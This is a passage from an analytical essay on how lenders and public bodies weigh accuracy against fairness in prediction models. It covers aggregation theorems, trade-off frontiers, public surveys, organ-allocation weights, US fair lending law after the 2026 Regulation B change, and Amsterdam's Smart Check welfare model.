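Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both fairness and accuracy should add up weighted scores for them. Kinney imagines a separate adviser for each measure, such as one who cares only about accuracy and another who cares only about the approval gap. Each adviser has a utility function, which assigns a number to every value of their measure. The advisers rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the person making the overall judgement also ranks them by an expected value. The crucial assumption is that if every adviser is indifferent between two prospects, that person must be indifferent too.

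Two coin tosses show why this assumption leads to addition. In the first, heads gives the lender an accuracy of 84.6% with a gap of 30.5 points, and tails gives it 83.5% with no gap. In the second, heads gives it 84.6% with no gap, and tails 83.5% with a gap of 30.5 points. Both tosses offer each adviser the same even chances, so both advisers are indifferent, and the lender must be as well. It follows that closing the gap is worth exactly as much at the higher accuracy as at the lower one. If that is true of all values, the overall value is a sum with one part for each measure. Kinney gets the general result from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955:

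overall value = *α* + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

Here *α* is a constant, each *u* is the utility of one measure, and each *w* is its weight. The lender's score is the simplest case, where both utilities are linear. The formula also allows squaring the gap, because it only requires adding the utilities, which can have any shape.

Kinney discusses an objection to this assumption from the philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who think that outcomes are what matter, and that a group can have good reason to reject a risk of disaster for one member even if each member is indifferent beforehand. Kinney considers the objection serious when the utilities represent the well-being of separate people, but not when they belong to imaginary advisers. This reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for the assumption, since nobody owes imaginary advisers equal consideration. A lender might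 well prefer the first coin toss because the second could leave it with a model that is both less accurate and very unequal.

Kinney would let such a lender add a utility function that depends on both measures. The theorem still holds, but it rules out very little, because the lender could put its entire judgement into that function. Kinney also notes that a different assumption, that one option must rank above another overall whenever all the advisers prefer it, does not lead to a weighted sum.

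The theorem allows any weights, even negative ones, so a lender that rewarded larger gaps would satisfy it. Kinney thinks people should deliberate to settle the weights and the shapes of the utility functions, and that only the adding up should be beyond debate.

An example with the COMPAS data shows how much depends on those shapes. Kinney defines each utility as 1 divided by the shortfall from a perfect score. COMPAS then gets 6.90 for equal opportunity and 2.18 for accuracy, so a person who cared only about equal opportunity would rate it more highly than one who cared only about accuracy, even though COMPAS became famous for its unequal errors. Taking the logarithm of the first figure lowers it to 1.93 and reverses the order. The two numbers have no common unit, so comparing them reveals little about COMPAS. Comparing several models under one fixed set of weights avoids this problem,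 and Kinney considers that the main use of the formula.

### Setting the rate before or after seeing the models

A lender can decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness before the developer builds any models, or after seeing the frontier of possible trade-offs. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) examines what could justify each approach. A decision-maker with clear requirements can state them in advance, and the developer can then search for a single model that meets them, which takes less computing. A decision-maker who is unsure learns more from seeing the whole frontier.

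Champion warns that trying a series of weights is a poor way to map a frontier, since evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced models. A developer who set *w* at 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 would find M1, M2 and M4 but not M3. Methods that improve both measures at once and keep every undominated model usually find more of the frontier.

These reasons support a method of search, but they do not show that any particular rate is right. Champion's closest thing to a recommendation is the suggestion, taken from earlier work on optimisation, that people without clear preferences will probably be most interested in a "knee". This is a point where the frontier bends sharply, so that a small further gain on one measure means a large loss on the other. M2 is a knee because mistakes per point jump from 1.3 before it to 5.5 after it.

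Where the curve bends, however, depends on how performance is measured. With the 6-to-1 costs used earlier, each point closed reduces the lender's earnings by 55 units between M1 and M2, 69 between M2 and M3, and 73 between M3 and M4. The curve is then nearly straight, and M2 no longer stands out. A lender that picked M2 as the knee would have to explain why it measured performance by the number of mistakes rather than by earnings.

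Developers who see the frontier first can also more easily choose a rate that justifies the model they already wanted. A lender could guard against this by writing down a provisional rate beforehand and recording its reasons for any later change.

### Valuing outcomes instead of gaps

A lender that sets a rate for trading accuracy against the approval gap can end up preferring a change that helps nobody. The variant of M3 in which the lender also refuses 360 applicants from group A makes 14 more mistakes than M3 and closes the remaining 4.5 points of the gap. Any lender willing to accept more than 3.1 extra mistakes per point would therefore prefer it to M3, even though group B gets the same loans as before and 360 people in group A lose theirs.

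In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied one type of classifier, the support vector machine, and measured each group's welfare by the number of its members who got a favourable decision. They proved that if a fairness limit affects which classifier is best but still allows some disparity, the developer can always tighten it in a way that leaves at least one of the two groups worse off and neither better off. In some cases, tightening it makes both groups worse off. Always preferring the "fairer" classifier therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option that is worse for some people and better for none. Their measure of welfare counts a loan that ends in default as a benefit, so it suits goods that help everyone who gets them better than it suits credit.

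Hu and Chen instead ask how much weight a decision gives to each person's welfare. They treat the decision-maker as a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's benefits, and infer the weights from the decision. For example, suppose the planner thinks the best way to divide a sum of money leaves Ann gaining twice as much as Ben from one more dollar. Then the planner must count Ben's benefit twice as much as Ann's. For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, many sets of weights usually fit the same decisions, just as a range of rates fits the choice of M2.

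The medical example in Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), *Designing equitable algorithms*, is easier to judge because the people affected all want the same thing from the decision. Screening for diabetes takes patients' time and money, and by one published estimate it benefits those whose risk is above 1.5%. In American survey data on 18,000 people, 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of black and 76% of white patients were above that threshold. If doctors screened exactly these patients, they would violate demographic parity.

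To equalize the rates without changing the total, doctors would have to screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The cut-off for white patients would fall to about 1%, so some would get a test likely to do them more harm than good. For Asian patients, it would rise to about 2.5%, and doctors would miss many who would benefit. Black and Hispanic patients would also lose some useful tests. All four groups would be worse off on average than under the single cut-off. Equalizing the share of diabetic patients whom doctors fail to screen would have similar effects, with cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

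Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter, see fairness constraints as rules of thumb at best, and think doctors should drop one that harms everybody. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could defend such a constraint on principle, but want its defenders to acknowledge the harm.

This approach still uses exchange rates. The 1.5% threshold implies that finding one case of diabetes is worth about 66 screenings. Nobody has to weigh one group against another, because screening one patient does not prevent doctors from screening another. The situation is different for scarce goods and for loans, where the interests of the lender and its borrowers can conflict.

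The second example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concerns such a good. An imaginary city has $10,000 for rides to court, which help people avoid jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live further away on average, so their rides cost more. If the city helps as many people as possible, 730 avoid jail and about 30% of the rides go to black residents. Raising that share to 50% means 20 fewer people avoid jail, and raising it to 70% means another 90 fewer. Even a city that looks only at outcomes has to decide how much the distribution matters. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) recommends putting that preference directly into the objective the algorithm maximizes instead of imposing parity, which may not reflect what policymakers want.

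### Asking the public

If ethical theory cannot determine how much accuracy to give up for fairness, the people who live with the decisions might be able to. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to choose among five ways of dividing rides to court. An equal division was the most popular, though many respondents wanted to give black residents more than half of the rides. Only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail.

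The most useful survey for the lender is *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025). In its second experiment, 594 people chose between two algorithms for approving loans. One decided correctly on 90 of every 100 applicants but wrongly refused more women than men. In the most unequal version, it refused 25% of the women who would have repaid and 5% of the men who would have repaid. The other algorithm refused 15% of both groups but was less accurate overall.

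The estimated chance that a respondent would choose the second algorithm was 83% when it was 2 points less accurate, 68% at 5 points, 38% at 10 points, and 15% at 15 points. Respondents were also more likely to choose it when the gap was larger. The published estimates imply that a typical respondent would be undecided at a loss of roughly 4.5 points of accuracy to close a 4-point gap, 8 points to close a 10-point gap, and 12 points to close a 20-point gap. The accuracy given up per point of the gap falls as the gap grows, but it stays above half a point in all three cases.

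That is far more than the lender needs. The gap in this survey corresponds to the gap in true positive rates, and even the last step, from M3 to M4, gives up only 0.12 points of accuracy for each point it takes off that gap. A typical respondent would therefore choose M4. But Mourali and colleagues told respondents that a wrongful refusal could stop someone from buying a home or starting a business, and did not mention what a default does to a borrower.

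People disagreed widely. The estimated chance of choosing the more equal algorithm was 66% for Democrats, 41% for independents and 34% for Republicans. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar split between Democrats and Republicans among 1,975 people given scenarios about loans, insurance and healthcare.

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, in either bail or lending. In the lending version, the pairs differed in their default rates and in the shares of white and minority applicants they wrongly refused, which Bansak and Paulson call false positives. Each extra point on a measure made respondents less likely to choose a decision-maker, by the following amounts:

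| One more percentage point of | Fall in the chance of being chosen (points) |
|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 4.3 |
| Wrongly refused minority applicants | 3.6 |
| Wrongly refused white applicants | 2.6 |
| Difference between the two refusal rates | 0.8 |

Bansak and Paulson conclude that fairness mattered least to respondents and found only limited differences between political parties. When asked directly, 24% of respondents named fairness as their top priority in lending, more than their choices would suggest.

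In the lender's case, however, these figures also support choosing M4. If the lender wrongly refuses more minority applicants than white ones, wrongly refusing fewer of them also narrows the difference. Reducing wrongful refusals of minority applicants by one point is therefore worth 3.6 plus 0.8, or 4.4, slightly more than reducing defaults by one point. Moving from M3 to M4 raises the default rate by about 0.6 points but lowers wrongful refusals in group B by 2.5. Respondents mostly wanted fewer wrongful refusals, so if the estimates carry over to these models, they would prefer M4 even if they placed no value on equality itself.

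*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) described the options in words instead of numbers. The study had 777 American participants, only some of whom answered the question about fairness and accuracy. The four options ranged from correct results with strong favouritism towards one group to "highly incorrect" results with none. The two options that leaned towards accuracy drew 75% of answers for mortgages, 68% for hiring, 78% for health insurance and 80% for prison sentences. This need not contradict the finding that most people would give up 2 points of accuracy, since few would want a lender whose results are highly incorrect. But nobody can derive a rate from these answers, because "slightly" and "moderately" mean different amounts to different people.

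The public could also supply weights for people's welfare. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a scale from 0 to 10. They fixed the importance of moving from 2 to 3 at 100. The median answer was 72 for moving from 5 to 6, and 49 for moving from 9 to 10. Respondents therefore gave about twice as much weight to a gain for someone at 2 as to the same gain for someone at 9, which is far from the absolute priority that the difference principle gives to the worst off.

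With these weights, the lender would choose M1. By the earlier calculation, group B gains 44 and the lender loses 132 in moving from M1 to M2, so group B's gain would have to count three times as much as the lender's loss to justify the move. The weights would give a ratio of two to one only if group B's borrowers were among the least satisfied people in the country and the lender's owners among the most satisfied, and even that ratio would not be enough.

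So the public's answers favour M4 if researchers ask about wrongful refusals, and M1 if they ask whose welfare matters most. The results also depend on the method. Layard and Oparina report that another British study, which inferred weights from choices between gambles, found much stronger concern for the least satisfied. Raising someone's satisfaction from 2 to 4 counted between about 8 and 50 times as much as raising someone else's from 8 to 10, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. In Layard and Oparina's own survey, 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. These respondents showed no extra concern for unhappy people, while those who found the questions clear showed more than average.

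It also matters whom the lender asks, because most members of the public will never apply to it, and people whom lenders have wrongly refused may see the choice differently. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* describes a survey that, for this kind of reason, recruited a balanced sample of 800 American welfare claimants and non-claimants. The survey asked about accuracy and speed, not fairness, but a lender could use the same design to compare the views of refused applicants, borrowers who defaulted and everyone else.

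*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) would build the public's answers into the training of models. It lets the people concerned assign weights to accuracy and eight fairness measures, and negotiate if they disagree. This allows for many views of fairness, but few people could say how much each measure should count compared with the others.

### Weights for donated organs

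American transplant policy is probably the best example of a public system that openly sets weights for competing aims. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the national rules for allocating donated organs, which must balance aims such as saving the most urgent patients and giving organs to those who will live longest with them. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, in December 2018 OPTN's board approved continuous distribution, which gives every patient a single composite score. A six-component score for lungs was approved in March 2023.

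The score has the form that Kinney recommends. In the glossary of OPTN's *Continuous distribution of kidneys and pancreata committee update*, a rating scale describes how much preference patients get within each attribute, such as medical urgency, and a weight reflects the attribute's importance relative to the others. These correspond to Kinney's utilities and weights. According to OPTN (2022), its kidney committee built the rating scales from evidence and worked on the weights by running an exercise in the winter of 2022 in which the transplant community ranked the attributes against one another. In its *Continuous distribution of kidneys pancreata request for feedback*, OPTN invited the community to take part and said the results would help the committees rank the attributes, though the committees, not the participants, draw up the policy.

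The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. This method could mislead a lender, because "importance" means little until someone specifies the amounts involved. Suppose the directors say that accuracy and equal approval rates are equally important, and the developer takes this to mean that the full range of each measure counts the same. Accuracy varies by 1.1 points among the four models and the gap in approval rates varies by 30.5, so *w* is 0.036 and M2 wins. As with Lockhart's way of rescaling moral theories, removing a losing option can change the result. Without M1, the ranges shrink to 0.9 and 15.5 points, *w* rises to 0.058, and M3 wins. The lender can avoid this problem by asking the directors whether they would accept 60 more mistakes to close 11 points of the gap.

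The lender could borrow a second idea from transplant researchers. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* describes how researchers worked out the weights that the previous lung policy implied for four key attributes. They thought the weights were useful mainly because people could compare them with the weights they believed the attributes should have. The lender could likewise calculate the rate implied by its past choices of model and ask its directors whether they agree with it. This method can't produce a weight for anything the old policy ignored, such as patients' height and their antibodies against donor tissue, both of which the lung committee wanted to add.

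Krynychka and Hartwig (2026) report in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* that transplant rates rose in early studies of the lung score. This is encouraging but does not show that the weights are right, since people who would weigh the aims differently would also judge the results differently. The main lesson for a lender from OPTN is that a committee can publish its weights, ask the people affected about them and revise them. OPTN can do this because it alone makes the rules for a whole country, whereas a lender that published its rate would have to consider what its competitors might do.

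### When no exact rate exists

Every method so far assumes that there is a correct rate, or at least that the lender can settle on one. Some philosophers doubt this because they think certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. If accuracy and equality are incommensurable, there may be no exact number of mistakes that narrowing the gap by one point is worth.

A simple test can reveal such cases. Suppose a director has thought carefully about M2 and M3 and judges neither to be better. To find out whether they are equally good, the developer describes a version of M2 that makes one fewer mistake in 10,000 decisions and is otherwise the same. This version is clearly better than M2, so if M2 and M3 were equally good, it would also be better than M3. But the director may well feel that one mistake is too small a difference to decide between the models, and still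 judge neither to be better. In that case, M2 and M3 were not equally good. The director also cannot have an exact exchange rate between fairness and accuracy, because such a rate would always make one model better unless they tied, and any improvement would break a tie.

Ruth Chang calls two such options "on a par". She argues that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor. If we imagine a series of sculptors from the terrible one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last, it is hard to believe that one small improvement makes comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although few people would say that one was more creative or that they were exactly equal.

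The director's reaction has less radical explanations. The director may not know which model is better, in which case more thought or better evidence about borrowers might help. Or "better overall" may be vague, like "bald", with no sharp boundary between the cases where it applies and those where it does not. The test alone cannot show which explanation is correct. All of them make it harder for a lender to use Kinney's theorem, which assumes that a single number can represent the value of each option.

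A developer can still narrow the choice of model without an exact rate, because people who can't name one can still rule some rates out. Suppose the directors are sure that closing a point of the gap is worth 4 mistakes and not worth 6, but can't be more precise. M2 is then better than M1, since moving from M1 to M2 adds only 1.3 mistakes per point. M3 is better than M4, since moving from M3 to M4 adds 6.7. Only the choice between M2 and M3 remains open, because that move adds 5.5 mistakes per point, and the directors have no settled view on rates between 4 and 6.

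If further evidence doesn't narrow the range, the lender may reasonably choose either of the two. It could draw lots, or let a committee that includes borrowers decide. Chang suggests instead that when options are on a par, people can give themselves a reason to choose one by committing to it. A lender might decide to be an institution that accepts a few more mistakes to treat the two groups more equally, and choose M3 for that reason.

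The lender should then stick to its choice unless something relevant changes. Suppose it starts with the improved M2, switches to M3 because neither model is better, and a year later switches to the original M2 for the same reason. Each step seems permissible, but the lender ends up with a worse model than the one it started with. A written record of the models it considered and the reasons for its choices would help it notice the mistake before the second switch.

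## How lenders and public bodies decide in practice

American lenders have had to compare models on both accuracy and fairness for decades, because federal law forbids discrimination in credit and they have long used statistical scores to decide who gets it. Few specify how much accuracy a given gain in fairness is worth. They rely on anti-discrimination law and their own internal procedures, which often limit how much performance they will give up for a smaller disparity.

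### Disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives

The two statutes that matter most are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers credit of every kind. Both forbid disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Courts have also read both as forbidding disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others without a good enough business reason. A lender can be liable for disparate impact even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

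A dispute about disparate impact has up to three stages. The person complaining shows that a practice produces a disparity. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. A lender that shows this can still lose if another practice would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA.

For the last stage, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, used to require that the lender's need be one that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by a practice with a smaller disparity. The National Consumer Law Center quotes this wording in its article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

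Much depends on the meaning of "as well". Someone who sued over M1 could argue that M2 halves the approval gap and makes only 20 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The lender could answer that M2 is less accurate, at 84.4% against 84.6%, or that it would earn the lender 24% less at the 6-to-1 costs used earlier. The word "reasonably" suggests that the alternative need not match M1 exactly, but it doesn't specify how large a shortfall is acceptable.

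The ban on disparate treatment also limits how the lender can get to M2. If the groups are races, the lender cannot lower group B's cut-off. It would need a model that applies one rule to everybody and gives similar results, which the developer might find by changing the inputs or the training settings. The discussion below assumes that the developer has found such models.

The first stage requires deciding how large a disparity must be to count, and the best-known answer comes from employment. In 1978, federal agencies issued hiring guidelines that generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This was a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and a smaller difference could still count if it was statistically and practically significant. Group B's approval rate is 61% of group A's under M1 (47%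 compared with 77.5%) and exactly 80% under M2.

Because the rule uses a ratio, a small gap can fail while a larger one passes. A lender that approved 20% of one group and 15% of another would fail with a gap of 5 percentage points, although M2 passes with a gap of 15.5 points.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* presents the amendments as clarifying what the statute requires. Under the new text, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic in order to favour or disadvantage people. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026)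 reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

The Bureau can change its regulation but not the statute, so courts will have to decide whether its reading of the 1974 Act is correct. Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts development corporations filed the second on 29 October 2026. When the rule came out, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that litigation could last years.

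A lender's duties depend on what it sells and where. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so they remain available for mortgages nationwide. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and reports that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing laws in May 2026. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislators have since passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement.

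NCLC opposes the rule and represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, but advice written for lenders is similar. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

The new rule also restricts an option that looked attractive earlier, keeping M1 and offering group B lower interest rates. If the groups are races, this would ordinarily be disparate treatment. The 1974 Act makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged groups or special social needs. Since July, however, the rule has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs.

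### What fair lending teams do

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors who had worked on discrimination in American lending. They approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and the participants came from dozens of organisations. The researchers sorted the interviews into themes, so they report what "many" or "several" participants said, without percentages. They spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their own firms generously. The interviews predate the new Regulation B.

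Most earlier studies of this kind looked at technology companies, which had no comparable legal duty. Black and colleagues describe research from before 2025 in which developers had trouble choosing a fairness measure or deciding which groups to put first, and sometimes misused the open-source toolkits meant to help them. Some of those companies had no team for this work. Black and colleagues also cite several papers on problems that lenders share, including two from 2025, *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning* and *Pragmatic Fairness*.

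Lenders are comparatively well organised. Every participant who worked for a regulated lender described a unit responsible for fair lending. Firms typically rate each model by risk and most closely examine those that decide who gets credit or at what price. Staff check whether any input acts as a proxy for race or sex, and some firms keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. They then measure disparities in the results, often with the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, though each firm decides how large a disparity requires action.

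One lawyer's firm instead compared a model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. In the running example, a model that predicted a 40% default rate for group B would pass, and the test would not require anyone to examine the 30.5-point gap in approval rates.

If a model fails its test, the firm usually looks for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Most participants described removing one input at a time, retraining, and checking whether the disparity shrank. A few described much more thorough searches, in which a firm built thousands of models, kept those within 1 to 2% of the best performance, and picked the one with the smallest disparity.

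Many firms also kept data on race away from the people who built the models, so that nobody could use it in a model. In some firms the developers could not see the test results. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. A developer in that position could not draw up a table like the lender's or choose from it.

### Who decides how much to give up

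Executives on the business side can reject the fair lending unit's advice. One engineer said an executive may decide that an alternative model is not worth its cost, provided the business accepts the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer at another firm did not think regulators expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions.

The business side also decides which alternatives count as good enough to consider. Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always set this threshold ad hoc. Staff responsible for the model's performance debated it with staff responsible for fair lending. One vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life".

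Many firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy to make a model fairer, and a former regulator knew of several that would accept none. According to one vendor, modellers often argued that a difference of 0.000001 in a model's AUC was meaningful. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate people who will repay from people who will default, with 1 being a perfect score. A lender could hardly ever tell from its test records whether such a small difference was real.

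The firms also measured performance differently. Some used AUC or a similar statistic, some used accuracy, and others forecast the money they would lose.

### Four rules and four models

The next table shows how much these differences matter by applying three tolerances like those in the interviews, and the four-fifths ratio, to the lender's five models in the running example.

| Rule | Models that qualify | Choice |
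|---|---|---|
| Accept no loss of accuracy | M1 | M1 |
| Use the most accurate model with an approval ratio of at least four-fifths | M2, M3, M4, M5 | M2 |
| Use the smallest gap within 1 point of the best accuracy | M1, M2, M3, M5 | M3 |
| Use the smallest gap within 2 points of the best accuracy | All five | M4 |

Any developer with the table could follow any of these rules, so practitioners do have criteria for reaching a decision. The rules meet the first of Buijsman's two requirements, a clear choice, but not the second, because they don't explain why the number should be 0, 1 or 2 points, or four-fifths.

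Agencies wrote the four-fifths rule, for example, to identify suspicious hiring practices, and nobody derived it from the effects of loans. M2 only just meets it. If the lender approved one fewer person in group B, M2 would fail and the rule would select M3, which makes 60 more mistakes. M2 would pass easily at a threshold of 75% and fail at 85%, but the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

A tolerance has a different weakness. It ignores differences in accuracy within the limit and rules out any model beyond it, however much more equal that model is. The zero-loss rule is the extreme case. A lender following it may still be able to reduce disparity, because equally accurate models can differ in disparity and the lender could search among them. But if the search finds only these five models, the lender keeps M1 however large its disparity is.

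The choice of performance measure can matter more than how much loss a lender tolerates. A lender willing to give up 2% of its accuracy chooses M4. At the same 6-to-1 costs, all the other models earn far less than M1, so a lender willing to give up 2% of its earnings keeps M1. Both lenders could truthfully tell a regulator that they accept a 2% loss of performance to reduce disparities.

### The argument from drift

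Two participants accused lenders of inconsistency. Models usually drift, or become less accurate in use, because borrowers and the economy change. One of them, a lawyer who worked for a vendor, pointed out that a firm may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it. If a loss of that size does not threaten the firm's safety, the lawyer asked, why does the firm refuse a similar loss when it would reduce a disparity?

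M2's accuracy is 0.2% below M1's, and M4's is 1.3% below. A lender that does nothing about a 2.5% decline cannot reject either model on the ground that even a small loss of accuracy is intolerable.

But lenders tolerate drift because retraining takes time and money. The tolerance marks the point where the improvement becomes worth the time and money. It does not show that the firm is indifferent to smaller losses. To justify M4, someone still has to say what closing the gap is worth.

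The accuracy lost by choosing M4 also adds to the accuracy lost through drift. Suppose the lender retrains when accuracy falls 2.5% below M1's original level, to about 82.5%. M1 can lose 2.1 points before that happens, and M4 only about 1.0. If accuracy declines at a steady rate, a lender that uses M4 will have to retrain about twice as often. That may well be reasonable in exchange for closing a gap of 30.5 points, and an executive can judge extra retraining more easily than a loss of 1.1 points of accuracy. The lender would also have to measure drift and LDAs in the same way. A firm that tracks drift by AUC and judges alternatives by earnings may be less inconsistent than it looks.

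Finally, a lender could become consistent by tolerating less drift instead of accepting more less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs). The argument therefore requires lenders to explain why they treat accuracy lost to drift differently from accuracy lost by adopting an LDA, which some could do, but it does not establish how much loss they should tolerate.

### Asking the regulator for a number

Most participants partly blamed regulators for the variety of thresholds, since regulators had never said how large a loss lenders should accept. Some were eager for the CFPB to set a figure, which would at least end the arguments between departments and stop firms from treating zero as the obvious default.

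Clear guidance has changed lenders' practice before. In 2014 the CFPB published a paper on estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses. Lenders mostly do not record race except for mortgages, and the paper gave them a way to test for discrimination that they believed regulators would accept. The method became common, but according to Black and colleagues, firms that could rely on estimates had less reason to collect data on people's actual race, which would have been more accurate.

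The interviews also contain evidence for giving firms discretion. Because regulators had not prescribed a method, some firms felt free to search large numbers of models, and one engineer's firm had adopted a newer technique that reduced disparities much more than removing one input at a time. If regulators had approved a list of methods ten years ago, they might have left these out. Several participants thought removing one input at a time no longer worked on complex models, yet many firms kept doing it because regulators had accepted it in the past.

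Other firms used the same freedom to do very little. One lawyer's firm often did not test models that relied on ordinary credit data, partly because the lawyer found the law and regulators' expectations unclear. An engineer who had also been a regulator distinguished between wanting to find a better model and wanting to show a regulator that one had tried. Much of the paperwork participants described served the second purpose.

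These findings support setting a numerical threshold more than they support fixing rules for the search. A regulator could forbid lenders to reject an alternative because of a loss below a certain size, and let them search for alternatives however they like. It would have to specify the performance measure, since 2% of accuracy and 2% of earnings lead to different models, and it would have to justify the figure. One modest option is the smallest loss that a lender can distinguish from chance. Even this would stop the lender in the example from rejecting M2 on grounds of accuracy. But the threshold would shrink as the lender collected more data, and it wouldn't reflect how much equality matters.

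A number's usefulness depends on the supervision behind it. Participants said they worried less about lawsuits than about routine examinations, in which regulators inspect a lender whether or not anyone has complained. One lawyer said of the firm's reviews that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Black and colleagues warn that a system built on regulators' discretion can change quickly with the government, and cite a CFPB memo that in effect ended reviews for disparate impact before the Bureau had changed any rule. Written rules can also change quickly. The CFPB repealed Regulation B's text on disparate impact, which had been there since 1977, five months after proposing to do so.

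### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A lender can make these decisions in private, but Amsterdam disclosed enough about similar decisions on welfare for outsiders to examine them. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, and avoid bias.

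Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model for assessing welfare applicants. It draws on a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newspaper *Trouw* and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which also published its own analysis of the model. The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past welfare investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age.

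Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

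City officials chose the third measure because they thought needless investigations do harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the second because they thought it was about the efficiency of the predictions rather than the effect on vulnerable people. Most of the lenders interviewed could not explain their thresholds as well.

However, this measure can be equal for two groups even when applicants with nothing to investigate are flagged more often in one of them. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others had applications that investigators considered worth checking. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch figure, about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been flagged, against 26% of the Dutch ones.

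For a lender, the equivalent of a wrongly flagged applicant is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Such applicants make up 7.5% of group A. In group B they make up 20% under M1, 13% under M2, 9% under M3 and 7.5% under M4. A lender that adopted Amsterdam's measure and wanted exact equality would choose M4.

The developers tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and they did the opposite among the other cases. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap widened on the second measure, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Lenders have a similar problem because they may have to check many combinations of groups, and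 participants in the American interviews said it is hard to reduce every disparity at once.

### What welfare recipients said

The city presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The members' comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to exclude age. But in March 2022 the members wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

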